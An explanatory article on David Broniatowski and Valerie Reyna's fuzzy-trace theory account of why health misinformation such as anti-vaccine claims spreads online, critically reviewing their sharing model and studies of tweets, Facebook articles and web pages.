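# David Broniatowski's gist-based account of why health misinformation spreads online

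## Fuzzy-trace theory and the argument about misinformation

Fuzzy-trace theory is a theory of memory and decision-making that Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed with Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at the same time, the exact wording or numbers and the meaning, and rely mainly on the meaning when they make decisions. David Broniatowski, a professor of engineering at George Washington University, applies the theory to what people share online. He argues that a post about vaccines or COVID-19 spreads when readers find a simple meaning in it that connects with their values, and that accurate facts without such a meaning spread less.

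*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, lists people's susceptibility to health misinformation and its routes of spread among the questions that remain open. Broniatowski came to these questions from research on how technical experts decide in groups. His early work, listed on the Decision-Making and Systems Architecture Laboratory's *Publications* page, includes studies of expert panels at the US Food and Drug Administration and a paper with Reyna on memory for stories. He and Reyna later built mathematical models of her theory and studied why emergency-room patients expect antibiotics.

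### Gist and verbatim representations

A verbatim representation is a memory of exact words, numbers or images, without their meaning in context. Gist is the bottom-line meaning a person takes from the same information. It depends on knowledge, culture and context, so two people can take different gists from the same sentence.

Broniatowski and Reyna use the flu shot as an example. An anti-vaccine message, citing a single study, reported that the shot induces a "4.4-fold increase in non-flu acute respiratory infections". A reader who can repeat that figure has a verbatim representation. From the same figure, a reader with no medical training may take the gist that the shot is "ineffective and dangerous", while an expert may conclude that the study has too many problems with reporting bias and confounding (other differences between the groups that could produce the result) to settle anything.

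Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, reviews experiments in which memory for the gist of sentences did not depend on memory for their wording. Psychologists of language had assumed that it would, because they thought people extract the meaning of a sentence from its wording and then discard the wording. In the experiments, participants studied sentences like "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". The researchers then tested whether participants recognized the originals, and whether they also "recognized" unseen sentences that fitted the meaning, like "The bird is under the table". In a test soon afterwards, whether someone remembered an original did not predict whether they would accept the inferred sentence. A week later the two were positively correlated, because by then people were judging both by the gist. When the researchers strengthened memory for the wording,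 through repetition and more immediate testing, the correlation became negative, because people used their exact memory to reject the sentence they had not seen.

People can even register a word's meaning without encoding its wording. The word "doctor" still speeds up a person's response to "nurse" when it is flashed too briefly for anyone to encode it. Reyna concludes from such results that people encode gist and verbatim representations in parallel, from the same stimulus. The verbatim representation fades quickly, and after a week or more people rely mostly on the gist. Someone who read about the 4.4-fold increase will probably forget the figure and keep an impression of danger, or of a weak study.

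Adults also prefer the simplest gist that a task allows, even with the exact figures in front of them. Reyna, Broniatowski and Edelson (2021), in *Viruses, Vaccines, and COVID-19*, illustrate this with a choice between two programs against a disease that will otherwise kill 600,000 people. One program saves 300,000 people for certain, and the other has a 50% chance of saving all 600,000 and a 50% chance of saving no one. Both save 300,000 people on average, yet most people choose the certain option. When the same programs are described in terms of deaths (300,000 die for certain, or a 50% chance that 600,000 die and a 50% chance that no one does), most people switch to the gamble.

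People switch because they compare the simplest gist of each option. In the first version, they compare "some are saved" with "some are saved or none are saved", so the certain option looks better. In the second, they compare "some die" with "some die or none die", so the gamble looks better.

### Values, and the rival theories

Gist alone does not produce a choice, because someone who cared nothing for human life would have no reason to prefer saving some people to saving none. Reyna and her co-authors therefore add core values to the theory. These are simple principles stored in long-term memory, such as "saving lives is good". People recall a memory more easily when the cue resembles what they have stored, and they store their values as simple gists. A message with a simple gist therefore reminds them of a value better than a table of figures does.

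The same gist can call different values to mind in different people. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and Moving Forward in Theories of COVID-19 Risky Behaviors*, Reyna, Edelson and Broniatowski (2021) imagine two people who hear a policy announcement and both conclude that the government is forcing people to vaccinate. One thinks of freedom and gets angry, while the other thinks of protecting people from disease and signs up.

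Reyna had applied this reasoning to vaccination in 2012. A healthy person may see the choice as between staying "okay" and getting a vaccine that could leave them either okay or not okay. Seen this way, the choice has the same structure as the lives-saved version of the disease problem, and it favors doing nothing. A person can see it this way without any false belief about the odds.

Recent data fit this account of vaccination decisions. In *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, Reyna, Edelson and colleagues (2025) studied flu vaccination among 722 young adults and 185 community members. Their models, which added predictors from fuzzy-trace theory to prior knowledge and other psychosocial factors, explained 62% of the variance in intentions to vaccinate among the young adults and 80% among the community members. They explained 37% and 59% of the variance in actual vaccination.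 These are statistical associations, and they concern the decision to get a vaccine rather than the decision to share a post about one.

Two older families of theory explain such choices differently. In expectancy-value theories, people weigh the perceived probability of each outcome against how good or bad it would be, so better information about risks and benefits should improve bad decisions. Reyna and colleagues grant that perceived risk predicts intentions to vaccinate, but they cite the disease problem as evidence against these theories. Removing the words about the chance that no one is saved should not change an expected-value calculation, because any probability multiplied by zero is zero. But when experimenters removed such words, people chose the two options about equally often, so the contrast between some and none had apparently produced the usual preference for one option.

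Dual-process theories divide thinking into fast intuition and slow reflection, which corrects intuition's errors. On this view, people share falsehoods because they do not stop to think. This is the rationale for accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether a post is true before sharing it. Reyna and her co-authors agree that prompts should help, but object that a lack of reflection cannot explain where a false belief came from. They also cite a study by Thoma and colleagues in which people who scored higher on a test of reflection reported taking fewer precautions against COVID-19. That result is a problem for dual-process theories, but it does not specifically support fuzzy-trace theory, because reflective people may just be better at rationalizing what they already wanted to do.

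### From an unexplained harm to a shared post

Broniatowski and Reyna's account of false beliefs begins with a harm that people cannot explain. For example, a child who seemed to be developing normally begins to show symptoms of autism, and the parents want to know why. People in this position try to "connect the dots", as Reyna puts it, by looking for an earlier event that would explain what happened.

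Vaccination is an obvious candidate for the cause of autism because symptoms often appear at around the age when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many parents will therefore remember a vaccination shortly before the first signs, whether or not the vaccine had any effect. A story that joins the two events gives them a causal gist, that vaccines cause autism. The claim is false, but it turns a coincidence of timing into an explanation. Similarly, an online report about the Zika virus blamed birth defects on a larvicide. Authorities spray larvicide where there are mosquitoes, and mosquitoes carry Zika, so the chemical and the birth defects appeared in the same places.

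The causal gist then brings a core value to mind. For the autism claim, that value is presumably something like "children should not come to harm". A person who accepts the gist and holds the value has a reason to warn other parents, and sharing the post is an easy way to do it.

This last step requires readers to find the story believable. In *The role of mental representation in sharing misinformation online*, Broniatowski, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) assume that most people value the truth and so choose to share what they perceive as true. People accept a false causal story more easily when they have little prior knowledge or hear it from friends.

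An official message about how vaccines work may do badly against such a story. The statement that COVID-19 vaccines use messenger RNA or viral vectors is correct, but it gives a worried parent no reason to vaccinate and doesn't explain what happened to a particular child. Reyna told Cornell Alumni Magazine that pro-vaccination websites urge people to get vaccinated without explaining the risks, the mechanisms or the approval process in a way that people understand, while anti-vaccination sites offer a coherent narrative. She wrote in *A scientific theory of gist communication and misinformation resistance* (2021) that misinformation can be more compelling than information when it provides an interpretation that makes better sense than the facts do. Telling a parent that the timing was a coincidence also takes away one explanation without offering another.

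The psychologist Christopher Wolfe, who is sympathetic to the theory, thinks it may underrate group membership. Certain gists about vaccines are much more common in some social groups than in others, and Wolfe (2021) suggests in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and the Battle for the Gist in the Public Mind* that people may want to see the world as their church, neighborhood or social media group sees it. Reyna and her co-authors already hold that social influences act on behavior partly by shaping the gist people form. But if a group shapes both how its members read a post and what they pass on, the theory is harder to test on sharing data, because gist and sharing will be correlated even where the gist did not cause the sharing.

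### Gist and truth

A gist can be accurate, as "Vaccination saves lives" is. People rely more on gist as they move from childhood to adulthood and from novice to expert, and the expert's verdict on the flu-shot study was as much a gist as the layperson's alarm. Wolfe warns against reading the theory as "verbatim bad, gist good", because a good decision needs the right gist. Expertise does not guarantee the right gist. In research on antibiotics for infections that were probably viral, almost no physicians held the mistaken gist that "germs are germs". But many accepted the gist that a sick patient might as well take a chance on treatment, and those physicians were more likely to recommend the drugs.

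Exact facts can mislead. A randomized trial in Denmark found no statistically significant difference in COVID-19 infections between people who were encouraged to wear masks and people who were not. A post reporting that result would be accurate. But the researchers called their results inconclusive, and they had not assessed whether masks protect other people from the wearer. Many readers nevertheless took the gist that masks don't work. Broniatowski often uses "misinformation" broadly, to cover false claims and also cases like this, where someone presents accurate facts so as to mislead. This matters because a fact-checker who examines only the literal sentence about the trial will find nothing wrong with it.

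### Three separate claims

It is easy to run together three claims in this work, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim in Broniatowski's account is that a clear gist makes people more likely to share a post, whether or not the post is true. His study of news articles about a measles outbreak, *Effective vaccine communication during the disneyland measles outbreak* (2016), bears on this claim. In *Marshaling the gist of and gists in messages to protect science*, the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson points out a problem with measuring gist. The theory concerns the gist *of* a message, which is in the reader's mind, but researchers who code articles or posts record a gist *in* a message, which is a takeaway that somebody wrote into the text. Researchers also have to identify the gist without looking at the share counts, because otherwise they could treat any popular post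 as having one.

Another claim is that misinformation carries more gist than accurate messages do. This does not follow from fuzzy-trace theory, since an accurate message can also have a clear gist. The claim would hold only if people who write accurate messages tend not to give them one. Wolfe reports some evidence for it. He and his colleagues found that web pages returned by searches expressing concern about vaccination more often contained misinformation, and more often had an overarching gist, than other vaccination pages did. This comparison does not show that the pages with misinformation were the ones with the gist.

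The last claim is that gist-based corrections, which briefly explain why a claim is false, work better than a bare denial or a list of facts. This could be wrong even if gist does drive sharing, because a reader may already hold a firm gist and a value that goes with it, and people can share a correction widely without it changing the minds of those who believed the original. Only experiments on corrections can settle whether they work, and in 2021 Reyna, Edelson and Broniatowski acknowledged that programs against COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy had not yet been fully tested.

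## A model of the decision to share, tested on vaccine tweets

In *To illuminate and motivate* (2019; in print 2020), Broniatowski and Reyna turned this account of sharing into an equation for the probability that a reader passes on a post. They used tweets about vaccines to test the claim that a clear gist makes people more likely to share a post. The equation began as a model of choices between gambles, where it is easiest to follow.

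### Votes, weights and motivation

Suppose someone can have $180 for certain, or a 90% chance of $250 and a 10% chance of nothing. According to fuzzy-trace theory, the person represents this choice at several levels of precision at once. At the categorical level, which is the simplest, the choice is between "some money" and "some money or no money", so the certain option looks better. At the ordinal level, which distinguishes only more from less, the gamble offers more money but a lower chance of getting it, so neither option looks better. At the interval level, which uses the exact numbers, the gamble is worth $225 on average, so it looks better than the certain $180.

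Broniatowski and Reyna (2016), in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, treat each level as casting a vote. The vote is −1 for the certain option, +1 for the gamble and 0 for indifference. The probability P that the person gambles is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

Here x lists the three votes, a lists their weights, and a·x is the weighted sum of the votes. The number b represents the person's general leaning toward risk, whatever the options are. The formula converts the total into a probability, which is 0.5 when the total is zero, higher when it is positive, and lower when it is negative.

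For the $180 problem, x = (−1, 0, +1). In the sharing paper, the weights are a = (2, 1, 1), because adults rely most on the simplest gist, and b is 0.5. The weighted votes add up to −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, and adding b gives −0.5. P is then 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38, so most people take the certain $180 even though a positive b favors the risky option. If all three weights were 1, the votes would cancel and P would be 0.62.

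The equation has predicted choices about gambles well. In the disease problem, where both programs save the same number of people on average, only the categorical level favors the certain option. But if experimenters mention only the chance that no one is saved, and leave out the chance that everyone is, the ordinal level favors the certain option too, so the total preference for it should double. In *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory*, Broniatowski and Reyna (2015) compared published experiments and estimated an average strength of 0.6 for the standard problem and 1.2 for the shortened one. With b at zero, that would mean a drop from 35% of people gambling to 23%. The doubling was a numerical prediction that could easily have failed. However, the researchers in those experiments wrote the options and knew every number in them, which is never the case with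 a post on Twitter.

### How earlier sharers change the choice

Broniatowski and Reyna apply the equation to sharing by replacing the gamble with the decision to share. The votes in x come from the reader's representations of sharing and not sharing, and the reader's core values determine whether each vote is positive or negative. The weights in a vary between people because those who are good with numbers can rely more on exact details. Motivational factors, such as a striking photo, go into b.

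The model also includes a social threshold, taken from a 1983 model by Granovetter and Soong in which whether someone joins in a behavior, such as spreading a rumor, depends on how many friends have already done so. While few people have shared a controversial article, a reader may lose standing by sharing it but not by keeping quiet, so someone who prefers not to be criticized will keep quiet. Once enough people have shared it, sharing may bring likes and reshares while keeping quiet gains nothing, so a reader who believes that "positive attention is better than no attention" will share.

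Some invented numbers illustrate how large the switch can be. As before, a = (2, 1, 1) and b = 0.5, but now only the categorical level contributes. Below the threshold, x = (−1, 0, 0), the total is −1.5, and P is 0.18. Above the threshold, x = (+1, 0, 0), the total is 2.5, and P is 0.92. The reader and the article are the same in both cases. Two equally appealing posts could therefore reach very different audiences because one happened to pass the threshold early.

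This part of the model doesn't depend on gist. Sharing can only leave the reader worse off below the threshold and better off above it, so a person who calculated expected values would start sharing at the same point. Evidence that people share what others have shared would fit the model, but also most other theories of sharing.

### Ten thousand tweets

The test used 10,000 tweets from November 2014 to September 2017. Each contained a word beginning with "vax" or "vacc" and had passed a software filter for relevance to vaccines. The filter let through some tweets about vaccinating pets and from fans of a band called The Vaccines, and the researchers left these in. Three raters labeled every tweet as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine or neutral. Their agreement was moderate at first (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so they repeated the exercise until they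 reached a consensus.

Nobody can read x, a or b off a tweet, so each part of the equation needed a stand-in.

| Part of the model | Stand-in in the Twitter data |
|---|---|
| P, the probability of sharing | Retweets per follower |
| x, the reader's representations | How strongly the tweet belonged to each of 50 topics |
| a, the weights on them | Readability, length and wording, number of sentences |
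| b, motivation | Images and other media, emotional words, whether Twitter had verified the account |

The topics came from latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. One of the 50 topics was the claim that vaccines cause autism. Because this is a causal gist, Broniatowski and Reyna expected tweets with more of this topic to get more retweets per follower. Another topic was a "link" between vaccines and autism, without the claim that one causes the other.

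The researchers removed 2,254 tweets from accounts with no followers, because retweets per follower can't be calculated for them. Of the other 7,746 tweets, 1,388 had been retweeted at least once and 6,358 had not. As in the earlier study of measles articles, the researchers separately analyzed whether a tweet was retweeted at all and how widely the 1,388 retweeted ones spread.

With 50 topics and many possible combinations of predictors, some were bound to look important by chance. So the researchers ran two different selection procedures and kept only the predictors that both picked. They then dropped any that were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Four predictors of retweets per follower remained. On tweets that had not been used for fitting, a model with these four predicted at least as well as larger models.

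The "vaccines cause autism" topic had the largest positive coefficient of the four. Its advantage shrank in longer tweets, which fits the idea that detail interferes with a gist. Tweets about vaccinating pets also did well. Tweets from verified accounts had fewer retweets per follower than other tweets.

The predictors of a first retweet were different. Images, other media and a verified account made one more likely. The "link" topic and a topic about rates of adverse events after vaccination also predicted a first retweet, but neither predicted virality. A topic about "big pharma" conspiracies did so only in tweets that the raters had labeled neutral. Broniatowski and Reyna conclude that motivation helps a tweet get its first retweet, and that after this "gist may be the engine underlying its virality".

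The contrast between "cause" and "link" is the most interesting result, because both topics concern vaccines and autism and differ mainly in whether they offer an explanation. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the virality analysis used 1,388 tweets, compared with 7,746 for the first retweet, so a real effect of the "link" topic could more easily have gone undetected. Showing that the causal topic spreads further would also require testing the difference between the two coefficients, but the published analysis reports only that selection kept "cause" and dropped "link". Broniatowski and Reyna also do not list the causal topic among the predictors of a first retweet, although their theory suggests it should be one.

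Later writers have sometimes overlooked this. *Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on predicting health decisions from social media, summarizes the study as finding that tweets with causal gists were "far more likely to be retweeted and to go viral", but the study supports only the claim about going viral.

### Did the study measure gist?

A topic is a group of words, and a tweet that calls the autism claim a myth uses much the same words as one that asserts it, so both could score highly on the topic. The raters' labels might have separated the two, but the virality model retained no term for a tweet's stance. The result therefore doesn't show that the false claim spread further than its denial, and it cannot support the separate claim that misinformation carries more gist than accurate messages.

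Broniatowski and Reyna concede that topics do not generally capture meaning in context, which depends on what the reader already knows. The topic model found its word groups without using the retweet counts, which guards against seeing a gist in whatever became popular. But someone still had to decide which groups expressed a causal gist.

The gap is bigger for the weights. In the theory, the weight *a* describes how much a particular reader relies on gist or on exact detail. The study had no information about individual readers, so it used the readability of the tweet instead, on the reasoning that some people cannot get a meaning out of a difficult text. That is plausible, but it makes the weight a property of the message. The study therefore tests whether short, simple tweets on certain topics spread, not whether people who rely more on gist share more of them. The paper acknowledges that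 these stand-ins are noisy and that its measures of emotion combined things psychologists treat as distinct.

Pet vaccination is an awkward case for this account. A causal gist is supposed to spread because it explains a harm, and a tweet about vaccinating a dog doesn't obviously explain one. Broniatowski and Reyna suggest that animals provoke emotion, which motivates people and also helps them retrieve core values. They may be right, but if an unexpected topic can be counted as motivation, gist or both after the results are in, its success is not evidence for either.

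Measuring virality by retweets per follower also tends to favor small accounts, whatever they post. Every tweet in the virality analysis had at least one retweet by definition. For an account with 20 followers, one retweet gives a score of 0.05, and an account with 20,000 followers would need 1,000 retweets to match it. The paper mentions this as a possible reason why verified accounts, which tend to have more followers, did poorly. It could also affect the result for the autism topic. If people with small accounts tweeted about autism more than others did, the topic would predict virality even if readers were indifferent to it. The analysis did not include the number of followers as a predictor.

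Finally, the data are observational, so the audiences, timing or friends of people who tweeted a causal gist may have differed from those of people who tweeted a mere "link".

### Networks

Researchers who study how information spreads have often found that the content of a message matters less than who posts it and how fast it spreads at first. Among the results Broniatowski and Reyna discuss, Petrovic and colleagues found that features of a tweet's author predicted retweets better than features of its text. Cheng and colleagues could predict the eventual size of a cascade (a chain of reshares from one original post) more easily from its speed and structure than from its content.

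They reply that these studies measured content at the verbatim level, by counting words and similar features, and so could not have detected an effect of gist. This is a fair criticism, but their own study had no data on who followed whom or on which earlier shares a reader had seen. It therefore could not establish that gist matters once network structure is taken into account, or test the social threshold.

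Herd behavior is a related explanation. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analyzed 126,301 rumor cascades on Twitter, with about 3.7 million retweets, and concluded that conformity at least partly drives resharing. This is consistent with Broniatowski and Reyna's model, whose threshold predicts something similar. But it means that a high retweet count may partly reflect earlier retweets, so comparing only final counts attributes the whole difference to content.

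### Habit

Another possibility is that many people share without taking in much of the meaning. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* that likes and comments train users to share, until just seeing the share button prompts them to do it. In their first study, 200 Facebook users chose which of 16 headlines to share. The researchers estimated that people with strong sharing habits shared 43% of the true headlines and 38% of the false ones, while people with weak habits shared 15% and 6%. The most habitual 15% of participants accounted for 37% of all shares of false headlines.

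There is reason for some caution about these numbers. In 2025, Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, from a project that rechecks published research, examined in detail the second of the four studies, which tested whether judging the accuracy of headlines first would deter habitual sharers. One of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news, and nobody had screened the online participants for inattention. The paper also gave percentages for a "weak habit" group whose cutoff was 0.87 on a scale that starts at 1, so no participant could belong to it. The percentages were predictions from a statistical model, and for strong habits they differed from the actual data by 15 to 24 percentage points.

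Clearer Thinking also objected to how the paper measured discernment, meaning the tendency to share true headlines and not false ones. For example, a frequent sharer might share five of eight true headlines and four of eight false ones, while an infrequent sharer shares two of the true ones and one of the false ones. Each makes the right decision nine times out of 16. But the odds of sharing a true headline are 1.7 times the odds of sharing a false one for the frequent sharer and 2.3 times for the infrequent sharer, so comparing odds makes the infrequent sharer look more discerning.

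The reviewers did not attempt a replication and said that the findings could still be true, but they looked briefly at the other three studies and saw some of the same problems. The original authors reply that they have replicated the results many times, including with attention checks, and that dropping the faulty question does not change the results. It is still likely that some people share far more than others, but it is less certain how little they care about what they share.

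Habit and gist could both be at work, since habit mainly explains why some people share more and gist is meant to explain why some posts are shared more. The equation can even describe a habitual sharer. If the weights in the earlier invented example are cut to a quarter and b is increased to 1, the probability of sharing is 0.62 when the categorical vote goes against it and 0.82 when the vote is in favor, compared with 0.18 and 0.92 for the original reader. This person shares a lot and hardly distinguishes between posts. If most retweets came from such people, gist would have little effect on how far a tweet spreads. But being able to describe habit this way is not evidence for the equation, because it only requires adjusting two quantities that nobody measured.

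### Group affiliation

Wolfe's objection, that people may adopt the gist their group holds, is harder to separate from the theory. An experiment he describes, conducted with Weil, suggests how strong the group's pull can be. It presented the claim that companies should not require employees to get the COVID-19 vaccine with one of two reasons, that a requirement would violate personal freedom or that companies cannot be trusted with a responsibility that belongs to government. Pilot participants had seen the first reason as conservative and the second as liberal. Conservative participants gave the claim itself so much weight that it made no difference which reason came with it. The study measured agreement, not sharing.

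Politics affects sharing decisions too. In the third study by Ceylan and colleagues, all the headlines were factually correct but politically slanted, and participants shared more of those that matched their own views. The gap was smaller, but still present, among people with strong habits. Pretus, Servin-Barthet and colleagues (2023), in *The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation*, note that people with extreme political attitudes create and spread a disproportionate amount of online misinformation.

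Broniatowski and Reyna's model does allow for the influence of groups. Whether a reader expects praise or criticism for sharing depends on who their friends are, and this expectation helps determine the votes in x. In their 2021 reply to Wolfe and other commentators, Reyna and colleagues propose future research on how social identity and affiliation influence gist.

The Twitter data cannot show whether opponents of vaccination retweeted "vaccines cause autism" because it explained something to them or because it is what their side believes. To separate the two, a researcher would have to give members of one group messages that all support the group's position and differ only in whether they include an explanation.

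## Evidence from Facebook and from COVID-19 posts

The Twitter study inferred gist from groups of words that tend to occur together. Three years earlier, Broniatowski, Karen Hilyard and Mark Dredze had assessed gist more directly in news articles on Facebook, by asking people to read each article and judge whether it stated a bottom-line meaning.

### News about the Disneyland measles outbreak

In December 2014 measles broke out among unvaccinated people at Disneyland in California. The outbreak led to 111 cases in seven US states, others in Canada and Mexico, and proposals for laws against vaccine refusal. The researchers collected 39,351 news articles from November 2014 to March 2015 that contained keywords about vaccines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, read 4,581 of them and recorded whether each contained statistics about viruses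 or vaccines, a story, or a gist. The researchers then looked up how many times people had shared each article on Facebook.

For example, a statistic might be that almost a third of children with measles have to go to hospital. Its gist would be that no risk of serious complications from measles is worth taking.

*Social Media for Hypothesis Testing* (Broniatowski, 2018) gives the full results for whether an article was shared at least once. The analysis also adjusted for length and readability. The confidence intervals below are calculated from Broniatowski's standard errors.

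| Feature of the article | Odds ratio for at least one share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | 2.27 | 1.69 to 3.05 |
| Image | 1.80 | 1.51 to 2.15 |
| Story | 1.41 | 0.97 to 2.04 |
| Statistics | 1.33 | 1.14 to 1.56 |

An odds ratio of 2.27 would raise an article's chance of getting a share from 25% to 43%. Gist was therefore the strongest of these predictors, but articles with statistics were also more likely to be shared. Articles with both did about as well as expected from the two separate effects.

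Stories had no statistically significant effect, and Broniatowski concludes that they work to the extent that they communicate a gist. The table supports this only weakly. The estimate for stories is slightly higher than the one for statistics, and it missed significance because it is less precise. The data are compatible with stories having no effect or doubling the odds of a share.

Among articles with at least one share, people shared the 257 with a gist 2.4 times as often, on average, as those without one. The comparison group was all the shared articles without a gist, and an article could contain both a gist and statistics, although the Reddit paper *Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models* describes the comparison as one between gist and "verbatim details (e.g., statistics)".

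Some of the 257 articles in the study expressed positive opinions about both supporters and opponents of vaccination. According to *Effective vaccine communication during the disneyland measles outbreak*, people shared these 57.8 times as often as other articles with a gist. Broniatowski's slides give the total of 257 but not the number that were positive about both sides. If there were only a few, one or two very popular articles could account for much of the difference. The researchers note that the result agrees with earlier research on acknowledging both sides of an argument, but 57.8 is too unreliable to use as an estimate of how much that helps.

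### Gist or opinion?

The study's definition of gist creates a difficulty because the workers recorded a gist when an article gave a summary opinion for or against vaccination. An article with a clear but neutral bottom line might therefore not have counted as having a gist.

*News Articles Are More Likely to Be Shared If They Combine Statistics* (Broniatowski, Dredze and Hilyard, 2015), an earlier analysis of 2,253 articles from the same collection, reported that people were more likely to share articles with "strident opinions", such as editorials, than articles with only objective facts. An editorial usually has a clear bottom line, but it may also anger readers, please those who already agree with it, or have a well-known author. The 2016 analysis did not adjust for the author, the outlet or whether an article was an editorial, so any of these could explain part of the advantage of gist.

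In the 2015 analysis, people were also more likely to share articles that emphasized harm from vaccines, but not articles that emphasized harm from the virus. This is consistent with the idea that frightening explanations of a child's illness spread well. But both kinds of article can have a clear gist, so gist alone doesn't explain why only one kind was shared more. Articles that supported vaccine refusal also tended to acknowledge that vaccines might give immunity, while pro-vaccination articles rarely mentioned harms from vaccines.

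Jamieson's distinction between a gist in a text and the gist in a reader's mind applies here. One gist in the measles articles was that parents who refuse vaccines over side effects can endanger others, including vaccinated people. A crowd worker can find that statement in an article, but a parent who distrusts vaccines may read it and conclude that the newspaper is trying to shame parents. Wolfe adds that gist representations are imprecise memory traces and not inherently verbal, so even a reader's own one-sentence summary only approximates the gist in their mind.

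Many people who share an article may not have read it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. People shared around 75% of the forwarded links without clicking on them first. They could still take a gist from the headline, but a bottom line in the ninth paragraph could not have influenced them. Measuring the gist of headlines separately would help settle how much this matters.

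Even with these problems, the measles study is a fairly direct test of whether gist is associated with sharing, because people judged whether each article had a gist and the researchers compared articles with and without one. It does not test whether misinformation carries more gist, since the sample was ordinary news coverage and the example about endangering others is accurate and favors vaccination.

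The researchers used their results to propose a script for doctors. The doctor first gives the statistics, including the fact that vaccines can have side effects, then says "So what I tell my patients is..." and finishes with the gist. Since the researchers only observed what people shared, they could not tell whether the script would persuade a hesitant parent.

### Scoring gist by computer

Because paying people to read millions of articles is impractical, Broniatowski and colleagues used features of the text as proxies for gist in the first two studies of their 2024 paper. They tested whether those features were associated with more sharing on Facebook. In their 2023 preprint, they describe the data as the largest public dataset of Facebook behavior available to researchers and present the results as evidence for fuzzy-trace theory.

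Wolfe, Reyna and others have developed one such proxy, the Gist Inference Score, which estimates how easily readers will extract a text's bottom-line meaning. Wolfe, Eylem and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding the landscape of web-based medical misinformation about vaccination* that a text scores higher if its words and ideas overlap from one sentence to the next, it has many logical connectives, and its verbs describe related actions. It scores lower if its words are concrete, easy to picture or very specific, because such words encourage readers to remember the wording instead of the meaning. *GisPy* (2022) introduced a free program that calculates the score, and showed that the program could distinguish high-gist from low-gist documents in three collections of news and scientific texts.

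Experimental evidence suggests that the score measures something useful. Researchers randomly assigned people to read high- or low-scoring texts about breast cancer, and those who read the high-scoring texts did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

But a score like this describes how easily readers can form a gist, not which gist they form. An article arguing that vaccines cause autism could score nearly the same as one arguing that they don't. The score also suits long texts better than short posts, since a single sentence like "vaccines cause autism" has no other sentences to overlap with. A correlation between such scores and sharing is therefore weaker evidence for Broniatowski's account than a correlation between sharing and a gist that a reader has identified.

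The Facebook dataset is so large that even a tiny association is statistically significant, so significance alone cannot show that gist is a major reason why people share. As in the measles study, the articles with more gist may also have differed in other ways, such as who published them.

### Does misinformation carry more gist?

Wolfe's research on web pages bears more directly on this claim and gives it little support. In 2020, Wolfe and colleagues used three search engines from five US states to look for information about vaccination, and cataloged 1,672 pages. They suspected 107 of presenting medical misinformation, and a public health expert confirmed 56 of these. Their definition was narrow, requiring a page to do more than call vaccines unsafe, for example by saying that they are unsafe because they are full of toxins.

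Raters then looked for an overarching gist, a pithy statement of the whole text's bottom line. They found one on only 32.7% of the pages with misinformation, narratives on 7.7%, and emotional appeals on 17.3%. Emotional appeals were significantly more common on these pages than on other high-traffic vaccination pages, which suggests that motivational factors may distinguish misinformation at least as well as gist does.

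The pages with misinformation also had a low average Gist Inference Score (−0.234). Wolfe and colleagues call this the pages' "Achilles' heel", because it probably makes the gist harder for readers to understand. Yet other websites were more likely to link to these pages than to other pages about vaccines. If a link is a form of sharing, misinformation seems to have spread through links even though its gist was not especially easy to understand.

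The group compared pages from searches expressing concern about vaccines with other vaccination pages. The results seem to favor the claim, since the first set contained misinformation more often and had higher Gist Inference Scores. But only 7.2% of the 531 pages in that set contained misinformation, compared with 2.1% of the 667 others, so the pages without misinformation could account for the higher scores. Wolfe and colleagues also cite research by Chin and colleagues, who found that misinformation about the human papillomavirus vaccine was more story-like than accurate information and used more familiar words. That should make it easier to understand, but a text can be easy to understand and still lack a clear bottom line.

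The ratings could be biased. The same raters judged whether a page contained misinformation and whether it had a gist. In the paper's account of their training, both examples of an overarching gist come from anti-vaccine pages, one of which claimed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lie about autism. The example of a page without a gist is a *Scientific American* article on whether vaccines are dangerous. Raters trained on these examples might find gists more readily in misinformation, which makes the low figure of 32.7% more notable.

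Accurate information can also do well on social media. *Social Media Sharing of Articles About Measles in a European Context* found that articles were more likely to drive public discussion if they contained educational or scientific information, or expressed anger, joy or sadness. The study did not measure gist, so the educational articles may have succeeded because they had clear bottom lines or for some other reason.

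*Narrative elaboration makes misinformation and corrective information regarding COVID-19 more believable* reports a more controlled comparison, an experiment that presented true and false statements about COVID-19 with and without added explanation. The explanation raised people's average willingness to share the true statements from 22.7 to 24.5, a small effect (about an eighth of a standard deviation). Willingness to share the false statements was 18.4 either way, although the explanation made them slightly more believable. Adding an explanation is not quite the same as adding a gist, since it also adds detail. Still, if explanations gave misinformation its advantage, one would expect them to increase willingness to share the false statements at least as much as the true ones.

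### Masks, flu and accurate facts

Much of the evidence from COVID-19 fits Broniatowski's account without testing it. For example, people shared the Danish mask trial as showing that masks don't work. To test whether that gist made the result spread, a researcher would have to take posts from similar accounts and compare those that only reported the trial's figures with those that added the conclusion.

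Supporters of vaccination also spread misleading messages. In *Not just conspiracy theories*, Jamison, Broniatowski and colleagues (2020) identified the 2,000 Twitter accounts that had posted most about vaccines in 2019. Of these, 905 opposed vaccination and 479 supported it. The researchers sorted the accounts' 80,153 tweets about COVID-19 into 35 topics, using the same statistical method as in the study of vaccine tweets. They labeled each topic by how reliable its most typical tweets were.

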